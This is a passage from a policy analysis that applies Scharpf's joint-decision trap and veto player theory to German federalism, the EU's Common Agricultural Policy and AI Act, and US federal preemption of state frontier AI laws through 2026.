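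These cases fit the theory well, but Scharpf developed it from the same German research, so they illustrate it rather than test it independently. They also show some of its limits. Joint programmes grew from 6.8% of federal spending in 1970 to 11.2% in 1977, but fell to 7.4% by 1983. In 1984 the governments took hospital finance out of the system. The federal government could partly escape the trap by committing less money, which didn't require the Länder to agree to a new formula.

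In his later work on Germany, Scharpf put more weight on political parties. Voters often use Land elections to punish the national government, which tends to give the opposition a majority in the Bundesrat during a crisis. The prime minister of an opposition-led Land may then block a federal bill to protect the Land, to resist a policy they genuinely disagree with, or to keep the government from looking successful before an election. On this account, the system becomes a trap mainly when the electoral motive dominates.

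From 2003, a commission that included leading federal and Land politicians tried to reform the system. Its chairs said members had agreed on about 80% of the issues, but the Land prime ministers rejected the whole package because of a dispute over education. In 2006, a coalition of Germany's two largest parties passed a federalism reform. The trap therefore makes institutional change difficult but not impossible, as Scharpf had said in 1988.

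### The Common Agricultural Policy

The European example is the Common Agricultural Policy (CAP), which set farm prices across the Community. France had productive farms and wanted to sell in the rest of Europe, while German farmers had higher costs and feared the competition. The two governments settled on an open market with prices close to the high German level. The Community charged levies on imports and promised to buy, at a guaranteed minimum price, whatever farmers could not sell.

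Because that price was far above production costs on the best farms, farmers produced more than people would buy. The cost of the guarantees rose from about 6 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984, about 65% of all Community spending. Consumers paid high food prices, and taxpayers paid again to store or dump the surplus. Small farmers in poor regions still did badly, because the farmers who produce the most benefit most from a price guarantee.

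Agriculture ministers had little reason to object, since the money did not come from their own budgets. Finance ministers had more reason, especially in Germany and Britain, which paid in more than they received. But any change needed unanimous consent, and governments agreed to even the limited reform of 1984 only under the threat of bankruptcy and British withdrawal. That reform introduced milk quotas and reduced some border payments. Germany then compensated its farmers with national subsidies, which the common policy was supposed to replace.

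The CAP is better evidence for why poor policies survive than for why governments adopt them. As Scharpf acknowledged, Germany supported high prices from the start for reasons unrelated to the unanimity rule. It wanted to protect its farmers, and it accepted the CAP's costs in exchange for an open market for its industrial exports. The unanimity rule mattered most once governments discovered how expensive the bargain had become.

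### Double vulnerability

Scharpf calls joint-decision systems "doubly vulnerable" because the centre may be unable to agree on a policy while the members may have lost the right to act on their own. Such systems may then solve problems less well than a single large state, and sometimes less well than a small state that has fewer resources but can act freely.

Joint decisions don't necessarily require member governments to give up independent action. Many federal constitutions give both levels concurrent jurisdiction, so members can act until the centre does. But governments that want a common market usually have to give up national rules that would divide it. They can then be left without either a national rule or an effective common one.

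California, New York and Illinois passed their own frontier AI laws while Congress was failing to pass a general one. An EU member state has much less room to act alone, because the AI Act generally prevents national governments from adding their own restrictions on developing, marketing and using AI systems. If a new danger appeared that the Act did not cover and EU lawmakers could not agree on an amendment, a national government might be unable to fill the gap. It would still have powers outside the Act, such as those over national security.

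### Bargaining and problem solving

Unanimity does not always end in bad policy. Much depends on how governments approach the negotiation, and Scharpf distinguishes between bargaining and problem solving.

In bargaining, each government pursues its own interests and agrees only if it does at least as well as it would without a deal. In problem solving, governments look for the best way to reach a shared goal and treat the question of who bears the burden separately. They may still argue fiercely about what the goal requires, but a government that accepts the goal can't defend a veto merely by saying that it does better under the old policy.

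In the example with A, B and C, problem solving would lead to the new policy because the policy raises the total from 10 to 17. Bargaining could lead there too, if B and C compensated A. B and C each gain 4 from the change, so each could give A one unit and still be much better off, and A would end up with 7.

Compensation often fails in practice. Governments can't easily put a monetary value on lost sovereignty or on disruption to how their ministries work. The cost of a new policy may be clear while its benefits are uncertain, so nobody knows how much compensation to offer. And if all the options involve losses, as in a shrinking economy, there may be no gain to share. Governments that distrust how costs are divided will also use their veto over the policy to get a better deal. This leads to the large packages of unrelated concessions that Scharpf saw as typical of European decisions.

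The Länder avoided some of these arguments with simple rules. Each Land received an equal share under an obvious formula, such as population. Where that was impossible, no Land received less than before in absolute terms. But these rules also sent money to places that did not need it and made it hard to respond to new problems.

Problem solving requires trust, which is easily lost. If one government honestly disagrees about the common goal, the others may mistake this for selfishness and retaliate. Small countries with a strong sense of shared danger sometimes cooperate even when decisions need near-unanimity, but Scharpf saw little of that sense in Germany or the European Community by the 1980s. He therefore thought negotiations would tend to revert to bargaining.

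### Why a single proposer helps

Negotiations among many governments can also fail because finding an acceptable package takes too much work. *The Joint-Decision Trap Revisited* (Scharpf, 2006; reprinted in *Community and Autonomy*, Scharpf, 2010) takes up this problem. Only the European Commission can propose most EU laws, which greatly reduces the work.

Suppose there are *N* governments and each has *a* separate concerns. If every government makes a proposal for each of its concerns, there are *Na* proposals on the table. Each of them may affect the *a* concerns of each of the other *N* − 1 governments. The number of impacts to examine is therefore

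*Na* × (*N* − 1)*a* = *N*(*N* − 1)*a*².

If the Commission makes one proposal, there are only *Na* impacts to check, one for each of the *a* concerns of each of the *N* governments. With 27 governments and three concerns each, that is 81 impacts instead of 6,318.

The gap widens as the EU grows. With 12 members, as in 1986, and three concerns each, the figures would be 36 if the Commission proposes and 1,188 if everyone does. Going from 12 members to 27 multiplies the work by a little over two in the first case and by more than five in the second.

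This helps explain why the EU has continued to legislate after taking in so many new members. But the formulas count only the effects to examine and leave out how strongly governments feel about them. If a proposal threatens something a government with a veto cares about, having only one draft will not win its consent. The Commission can make a deal easier to find only when the governments' interests allow one.

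### Courts and the Commission acting alone

Some European decisions avoid the trap because member governments do not vote on them. The European Central Bank sets monetary policy for the euro area, the Commission applies competition law to companies and controls state subsidies, and the European Court of Justice interprets EU law. Scharpf calls this mode of policymaking "non-political", meaning that neither elected governments nor the European Parliament makes the decisions. Each institution can decide much as a single actor would, so it avoids the Council's negotiation problems.

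Such institutions also gain freedom when lawmakers cannot easily agree, as Tsebelis noted of the Court. If governments dislike the Court's interpretation of an EU treaty, they can reverse it only by amending the treaty, which all 27 states must agree to and ratify. Reversing its interpretation of ordinary legislation is easier, but still requires a Commission proposal and broad support in the Council and Parliament.

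A court can strike down a national rule that obstructs trade, but it can't write a detailed European regulation to replace it. Scharpf calls removing national barriers negative integration and creating common rules positive integration. European institutions can achieve much negative integration without the Council, but positive integration usually requires legislation.

Governments can agree on common rules for products more easily than on common rules for how factories operate. Countries with strict product safety standards can often keep out imports that fail them, so exporters in countries with laxer standards also want a common rule. But a country generally can't exclude a product because its maker paid low wages or polluted a river abroad, so governments with low standards have a cost advantage to defend.

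The AI Act looks closer to a product rule in this respect. Developers outside the EU must comply if they put a general-purpose model on the EU market, even though many of their duties concern how they test and secure the model. A member government could not give its own developers a cheaper route into that market by setting lower national standards. This should make agreement easier than on wages or taxes, although governments can still disagree about how strict the common rule should be.

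### How the EU gets out of the trap

In *The EU's Decision Traps* (2011), Gerda Falkner and colleagues looked for ways out of the trap in nine policy areas, from agriculture to foreign policy. They found many, according to Leiren's review of the book. The most effective were decisions that the Commission or the Court imposed on governments. Katharina Holzinger and others also found that governments reached agreement by using vague wording, granting exceptions to particular countries or dividing a proposal into stages. In financial regulation, lawmakers agreed on a general framework and left the details to specialist committees.

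The Commission can also make a refusal to legislate less attractive. If a case is pending before the Court, governments may prefer to write a law themselves rather than wait for a judgment they can't control. *Social Policy* (Martinsen and Falkner, 2011) describes how the Commission used this argument to win support for the Equal Pay Directive of 1975. The Court later ruled that individuals could rely directly on the treaty's equal pay clause, which none of the governments had foreseen when they signed the treaty in 1957.

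Another way out of the trap was to choose a different legal basis. Most social legislation needed unanimity, but from 1986 governments could adopt measures on workers' health and safety by qualified majority. Margaret Thatcher accepted this change because she thought the subject too technical to matter. The treaty's key terms were unclear, and the other governments used the clause for measures such as limits on working time.

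The Commission also moved some disputes out of the Council by inviting employers and trade unions to negotiate. If they reached an agreement, the Council could turn it into law. This produced far less, leading to only three binding agreements across all sectors in almost 20 years, on parental leave, part-time work and fixed-term contracts. Employers rarely compromised unless they expected legislation anyway.

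Health care shows how an exit from the joint-decision trap can leave governments worse off by their own standards. Governments had kept the organisation of health care national, but in 1998 the Court ruled that medical treatment was also a service under the EU's free movement rules. Later rulings let patients get non-hospital treatment in another member state without prior approval from their home system. Critics called for a treaty amendment, but the governments never passed one. Martinsen and Falkner call this a "court-decision trap", in which governments can't reverse a ruling even if they all dislike it. But they also report that the governments did not make the issue a priority in the next treaty negotiations, so the ruling may have stood because governments didn't try hard enough to reverse it, not because they were trapped.

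According to the publisher's summary of the book, given by Akademika, most exits from the trap are outside politicians' immediate grasp, so they may not be available when a problem becomes urgent. A minister can't arrange for a suitable case to reach the Court, for example. Scharpf concluded in his own chapter that the basic model still held but needed to include the Court and the Commission as strategic actors.

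Leiren points out a serious weakness in the evidence. Nearly all the chapters studied cases in which the EU did escape the trap, and most did not test other explanations. They can therefore show how escapes work but not how often attempts fail.

Research on trade agreements has a similar problem, though it includes one clear failure. Gheyle's *The Curious Non-Stalemate of EU Trade Policy* examines agreements that had become publicly controversial and that a single government or parliament could block. In 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia held up the EU's agreement with Canada for about ten days, until political pressure and an additional legal text explaining the agreement persuaded its leader to give way. The Commission has since tried to avoid such disputes by separating the most controversial parts of an agreement from the rest. It concluded nearly all the deals in the study, but not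 the one with the United States.

### Does the trap apply to the United States?

State governments do not vote on federal legislation, so Congress's failure to pass a general law on frontier AI lacks the first condition of the trap, though it looks similar. Scharpf used the United States as his contrasting case. Voters elect both chambers of Congress directly and choose the president through the Electoral College, and the federal government can carry out its laws through its own agencies.

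California's governor can lobby against a federal bill that would override SB 53, and the state's members of Congress may oppose it, but the state government cannot veto it. The winset and the filibuster therefore explain deadlock in Congress better than the joint-decision trap does.

The distinction affects the remedy. In a joint-decision system, a reformer might try to let the centre act without the member governments. That would not help Congress act, because the member governments are not blocking it. The reformer would need to win over enough senators, change the filibuster or let the states act.

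The states do not suffer from double vulnerability, because they can keep regulating AI while Congress is deadlocked. They would suffer from something like it if Congress suspended their laws and then failed to agree on a federal standard, but even then the cause would be disagreement within Congress.

American states could still create a joint-decision system themselves. Suppose California, New York and Illinois signed an agreement to apply identical rules to frontier developers and to change them only by common consent. Developers would gain uniformity, but if the rules became outdated, any one of the three governments could keep them in place.

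### Does it apply to EU legislation on AI?

EU legislation on AI meets the first condition, because member governments vote on it in the Council. It does not need their unanimous consent. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, the Council adopts about 80% of EU legislation by a voting rule that has two requirements:

- at least 55% of member states, which means 15 of the 27, vote in favour;
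- those states have at least 65% of the EU's population.

Thirteen EU states can block a law by withholding their votes. A smaller group can block it if it includes at least four states and more than 35% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's people, but they still need a fourth country to stop a law.

In the example with A, B and C, a majority vote would let B and C adopt the new policy over A's objection. In the Council, A would need allies to block it. Scharpf still counts EU lawmaking as a joint-decision system because it requires a Commission proposal, very broad agreement among governments and a majority in Parliament. But the trap is weaker, since a single government can no longer keep an old policy in force.

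In 1988 Scharpf doubted that majority voting would make much practical difference, because he expected governments to keep protecting each other's vetoes. The large wave of single market laws that followed counts against that prediction. Scharpf later admitted that he had not anticipated it, though he attributed part of the EU's success in opening markets to the European Court of Justice.

The vote on the AI Act is consistent with both views. After negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, France led the objections. Briganti (2024) reports that France had support from Italy and Germany and feared that Europe would fall behind in developing the technology. IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* adds Austria to the countries with reservations. Those four governments could have formed a blocking minority. Germany's digital minister dropped his opposition after a compromise,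 and in February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 states approved the text.

Unanimous approval might mean that governments still prefer consensus, as Scharpf expected, or that the remaining critics saw they would lose and joined the majority. It therefore does not show that each of the 27 governments had a veto. France could not have blocked the Act without at least three other governments, so it had little chance after Germany changed its position.

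The EU has also amended the Act, adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026, just over two years after the original law. The default condition probably encouraged a quick decision, because without an amendment the existing rules on high-risk systems would have started to apply on August 2, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* notes. The amendment is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the trap, in which a single government that preferred the old timetable could have kept it.

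The strong version of the trap still applies to changes in the EU's treaties. Every member state would have to agree to give the EU a power over AI that the treaties do not allow, or to change the Council's voting rule. A government that had been outvoted on an AI law could block a change that would make it easier to outvote governments in future.

Lawmakers have made one important part of the AI Act easier to change than it would be through ordinary legislation. The Commission can amend the compute threshold for models with systemic risk by a delegated act, a measure that the Council and Parliament have authorised it to adopt on its own. The change takes effect unless Parliament or a qualified majority of governments objects in time, so disagreement among the governments doesn't block it.

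## Federal preemption: whether one national rule should replace state AI laws

Congress can preempt state regulation of frontier AI without any state's consent. Some members of Congress and the Trump administration have been trying to do so since 2025. As of early December 2026, none of their bills had become law, so the state laws still applied. The proposals have changed from a ten-year ban on state rules, with nothing to replace them, to a national minimum that states could exceed.

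### Forms of preemption

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. In **express preemption**, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. Courts can also infer preemption from a statute that has no such clause. **Conflict preemption** applies when it is impossible to obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. **Field preemption** applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves the states no room to regulate, as with nuclear safety.

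Conflict and field preemption depend on existing federal law, and Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI. Courts therefore have little reason to strike down California's SB 53 on either ground, so opponents of state laws want Congress to enact an express preemption clause.

A preemption clause can take several forms. A federal **floor** sets a minimum and lets states be stricter. The Center for American Progress gives the Clean Air Act as a model. A federal **ceiling** bars states from going further than the national rule. A **moratorium** suspends state authority for a fixed time, with or without a federal standard to replace it.

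An invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose that, on the scale of strictness from 0 to 10, one state has no rule, another has a rule at 4 and a third has a rule at 6, and Congress is considering a national standard of 3.

| | State with no rule | State with a rule at 4 | State with a rule at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Federal floor at 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Federal ceiling at 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
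| Moratorium | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that releases the same model everywhere will often build it to meet the strictest state's rule, which here is 6. For that developer, the floor leaves the effective standard at 6, the ceiling lowers it to 3, and the moratorium removes it.

### The moratorium of July 2025

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws into their 2025 budget bill. Senators cannot filibuster a bill under the budget reconciliation procedure, which removed a veto point and meant the bill needed only a simple majority. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so they could pass the moratorium without any Democrats, but four Republicans could strip it out by joining the 47 members of the Democratic caucus.

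The moratorium was broad enough to threaten laws that had nothing to do with frontier AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about her state's protection for musicians against AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a shorter version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, and then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

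Opposition to the clause was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the clause was clearly going to lose. A handful of Republicans who preferred the existing state laws to no rules at all probably decided the outcome. After the attempt failed, those laws stayed in force and states could still pass new ones. California's governor signed SB 53 less than three months later.

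### The defence bill of late 2025

Supporters next tried to attach preemption to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year. A member who dislikes one clause has to weigh it against losing the whole bill. This can win votes for a clause that would fail on its own, but only if opponents believe its sponsors would sacrifice the bill to keep it. Opponents of preemption apparently did not believe this.

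President Trump backed the attempt to preempt state AI laws, but in November Fortune's *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (2025) reported resistance in his own party. State politicians from both parties also objected. In *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states* (Whitford, 2025), James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, said that preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice".

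In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat of preemption to an unusual coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who opposed a moratorium on state AI laws without a strong federal alternative.

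The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, had expected any wider deal to fail too. Supporters could not overcome a filibuster alone, and there might be no compromise that both the industry and its critics would accept (in Tsebelis's terms, an empty winset). State law again remained in place, and later that month New York's governor signed the first RAISE Act.

### The December 2025 order in court

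On December 11, 2025, soon after the defence bill defeat, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order bypassed Congress but could not itself displace state laws. Instead, it puts pressure on states by barring those with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money and directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The Justice Department memorandum that created the task force lists legal grounds for challenging state AI laws, including that some unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That claim rests on the Constitution, so it doesn't need a federal AI statute, but it is hard to win against a state that treats local and outside companies alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's restrictions on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

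In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department was due to flag other onerous state laws by March 11. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law*, one of the Justice Department's arguments is that the law's exemption for AI systems that companies use to increase diversity authorises unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution requires. SB 53 has no such exemption, so this argument would not apply to it.

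Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court rules on the company's request for an injunction, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. xAI got temporary relief without a court finding the law invalid.

Minnesota kept its law banning AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI challenged the law under the First Amendment, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On September 4 the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after it was signed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and xAI appealed.

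Neither of these laws deals with catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the cases are weak evidence about how SB 53 would fare in court. A company might argue that SB 53's publication duties are compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts, but that is an inference from xAI's approach in Minnesota. A successful lawsuit would remove a state law without creating a national standard.

### The Great American AI Act

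In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" while leaving states some authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 attempts, it paired preemption with binding federal duties.

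The bipartisan draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on the use and deployment of AI. California would have lost a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would still have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo audits, and state attorneys general could have enforced these federal duties.

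Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, objected that the draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. The critics were right on this point, because a state could have enforced the national rule but could not have added a duty for developers if a new danger appeared.

The draft had little chance in Congress. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal framework so far but noted that neither sponsor seemed to have the backing of party leaders. The Washington Legal Foundation's blog (WLF, 2026) concluded that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise. The sponsors released the draft for comment and never brought it to a vote, so state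 law was again the default.

Under the three-year limit, states would have regained their powers unless the House, the Senate and the president agreed to extend the ban. Permanent preemption would normally need to pass only once, and its opponents would then need a new law to restore those powers. The expiry date should make preemption easier for a sceptical legislator to accept, though it gives companies less certainty about the rules after the third year.

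### The FRONTIER Act and the change to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan revised the frontier sections of their draft over seven weeks, and Capitol Releases describes the result as a narrower form of preemption. They introduced the revised sections on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, or incident reporting.

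The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the July bill's preemption clause. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules on how people and businesses use AI. The clause was narrower than the June draft's but possibly more lasting, since the summary mentions no expiry date.

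The federal duties would have been stricter than the state laws in some respects. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have needed a federally licensed organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. The bill would have given the federal government exclusive authority to write rules on these subjects, but state attorneys general could again have opted in to enforce them alongside federal authorities.

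Critics found two gaps in the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* agrees that the protection for employees is gone, and warns that the bill displaces named state laws although its own rules might not survive review. If a court struck down the federal duties but left the preemption clause, Section 9, in place, developers would be bound by neither the federal duties nor the displaced state laws. Congress could prevent this by having preemption apply only while the federal duties are in force.

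LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee. If Congress does not pass it before the new term begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

On November 19, after the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that give people stronger protection than the federal bill. The full text was not yet public as of November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast.

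The revision answers Carson's objection but gives up most of the uniformity the industry wanted. Illinois could keep a tougher audit, for example, and another state could add its own. Courts might also have to decide which rules count as more protective. If a state required faster public disclosure of a security flaw, while the federal rule kept such reports confidential until a fix was ready, each government could claim that its rule protected people better.

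*October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic circulated its own draft federal bill in October that would displace SB 53, and promised to change the wording after safety advocates criticised the draft.

### What changes when Democrats control Congress

Democrats will become the agenda setters in January 2027, when they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. They plan bills on independent testing and liability for harm, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. But Senate Republicans can still filibuster a bill, and the president can veto it. Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

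A simple model shows what a deal would require. Suppose the state laws together are equivalent to a single rule at 4 on the scale of strictness. The president's ideal point is 2 and the Democrats' is 6. Each side's loss is the distance between the rule and its ideal point. The president loses another 3 if rules differ between states. If states can no longer set stricter rules, Democrats lose another 0.5 or 3, depending on how much they value that state power. Each side accepts a bill only if it reduces that side's total loss.

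| | President | Democrats who care little about state power | Democrats who care a lot about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws continue, at 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| National ceiling at 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| National floor at 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The president would accept a national rule stricter than current state laws in exchange for uniformity. Democrats would accept it only if they cared little about state power. They would favor an equally strict federal minimum however much they cared about state power, but the president would veto it because it would make the rules stricter and still let them vary by state.

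House Democrats' rejection of the June draft and Trahan's switch to a floor suggest that many Democrats care a lot about state power. If so, the theory predicts that no general frontier AI law will pass while Trump is president, with or without preemption. The state laws, the executive order and its lawsuits would all continue. After the election, different people would write the bills, but they still would not produce one that every veto player prefers to the status quo.

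This prediction applies the theory to invented numbers. The clearest evidence against it would be a law signed by Trump before January 2029 that imposes strict duties on developers and lets states go further. A law that suspended state rules without setting a federal standard would also count against it, because Democrats would have had to let it pass.

A narrow federal law would be less surprising. Members of both parties have sponsored bills on shutting down dangerous systems and on tracking AI agents, and such bills may leave state powers intact. A clause in a must-pass bill would be harder to interpret, because the president might sign the bill for its other provisions.

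Preferences could also change. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome presidential opposition. Trump might then want a stricter rule, or two-thirds of each chamber might override his veto. Either outcome would make the forecast wrong without refuting veto player theory, which takes preferences as given.

Other observers see more room for agreement. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but think the elections could lead to a federal standard. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the need to survive a veto as an advantage because it could push Democrats towards lighter regulation. Both outcomes are possible if the president values uniformity highly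 and Democrats are willing to trade it for concessions.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a single rule often begin with compliance costs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. S&P Global (2025) reports that the rest comes from cheaper government purchasing.

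The estimate therefore depends on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, and it covers AI rules in general, so it is weak evidence about the frontier laws. The Justice Department argues in its memorandum that a patchwork is especially hard on start-ups, but SB 53 and its counterparts apply only to frontier developers, and most of their duties apply only to the large ones. The three laws are also very similar. The cost argument is stronger for future laws, since complying with fifty different audit rules would be a real burden for a developer.

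Spillovers between states are a more persuasive argument for preemption. If developers build one model to meet the strictest state's rules, Californians in effect choose rules for Texans, who cannot vote in California. In *Lawfare*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer warned of a "growing patchwork of parochial regulatory policies". But a state with weak rules also imposes risks on its neighbours, because a cyberattack by an AI model could hurt people in every state. Those risks justify a national minimum standard, and only the spillover of regulation supports limiting how strict state rules can be.

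The national security argument for preemption is that no state can match federal agencies' classified information, testing expertise and responsibility for dealing with foreign governments. This is a strong reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't show that states must stop. Supporters of a federal ceiling would need to identify a duty under state law that makes the country less safe. A duty to publish details that help an attacker could do so, but SB 53 lets developers remove such details from their reports.

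Frazier and Thierer also worry that state rules could slow American companies in their competition with China. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a reply on the New York State Senate's website, objects that this exaggerates the drawbacks of regulation and minimises those of having none. They disagree about how much the rules slow developers down. Duties to publish plans and report incidents probably slow them very little, while requiring approval before each release could slow them a lot.

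### The case for state authority

Defenders of state laws argue that states can experiment. Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic case in 1932, writing that one state could try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. Frontier AI rules have followed roughly this path. California required transparency, New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, then described the June draft as turning the leading state laws into nationwide standards.

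However, Congress mostly learned from the states how to write a law. Nobody yet knows whether any of the three laws prevents catastrophes, which are rare enough that comparing states may never settle the question. If developers follow the strictest rule everywhere, there is also no comparison group that doesn't follow it. States can still learn about practical matters, such as whether a shorter deadline produces worse incident reports. Brandeis's assumption that an experiment affects only one state does not hold for a model that people use everywhere.

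States can also act when the federal government does not. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the attorney general's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Bonta could sue without waiting for Washington, although the Federal Trade Commission had already sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

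One objection is that state laws may cause federal inaction, both by moving the status quo into the core and by making legislators feel less urgency. The record since 2025 suggests that state laws can also encourage federal action, because they give developers a reason to want a federal bill and to concede more to get one. The first proposals included no federal standard, the June draft added audits, and the November revision added a floor. After the defence bill defeat, Transformer predicted that the industry would have to concede more next time.

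### Evidence from mortgage lending

The strongest objection to the 2025 moratorium was that it would remove state protections without replacing them. Mortgage lending offers a way to test whether this kind of preemption does harm. Beginning with North Carolina in 1999, many states restricted predatory loans, such as those with very high fees or heavy penalties for early repayment. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, exempted those banks and their lending subsidiaries from most of these laws. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey them.

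In *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2012) treated the 2004 rule as a natural experiment. Lending became riskier across the country in those years, so comparing national banks' loans before and after the rule would be misleading. Default rates at lenders that still had to follow state law provide an estimate of how much defaults would have risen anyway. States without strong lending laws provide another check, since the exemption changed little there.

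These invented default rates show how such a comparison works:

| | Before 2004 | After 2004 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| National banks, states with strong laws | 8% | 15% | 7 points |
| Other lenders, states with strong laws | 9% | 13% | 4 points |
| National banks, states without strong laws | 12% | 17% | 5 points |
| Other lenders, states without strong laws | 13% | 17% | 4 points |

In the states with strong laws, defaults at national banks rise by 3 points more than at other lenders. In the other states the gap is 1 point, which must have some cause other than preemption. Subtracting that 1 point leaves an estimated preemption effect of 2 points.

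The study found that preemption increased risk. After the exemption, national banks' loans in states with strong laws became more likely to default relative to the comparison loans. This suggests that the state laws had been restraining lenders and that federal supervision did not fully replace them. The result does not show that preemption was the main cause of the foreclosure crisis, since most subprime loans came from lenders other than national banks. Something else that affected only national banks in those states could have biased the result.

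The exemption also left some federal protection in place, because the Comptroller's rule prohibited loans that relied mainly on the value of the home without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. The lesson for AI is therefore that the strength of a federal standard matters, not just its existence. The study is strongest as evidence against the 2025 moratorium, which included no federal standard. It is weaker evidence against the FRONTIER Act, whose duties matched or exceeded many of those in the state laws.

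Congress did not correct the mistake until 2010, when it restored state authority over the banks' lending subsidiaries after the financial crisis had changed what legislators wanted. If Congress preempted state AI laws permanently and the federal standard proved too weak, restoring the state laws would require agreement between the House, the Senate and the president, which has been hard to reach since 2025.

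## Divided enforcement of the EU AI Act

The European Commission and the member states enforce different parts of the EU AI Act. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the products that companies build on them. Governments had to agree on this division when they passed the law, but an authority doesn't need their agreement to open a case, so slow enforcement may have different causes from slow lawmaking.

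### Models and systems

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. A system is something people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. It may run on a model from another company. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls the Act's mix of central and national enforcement a hybrid.

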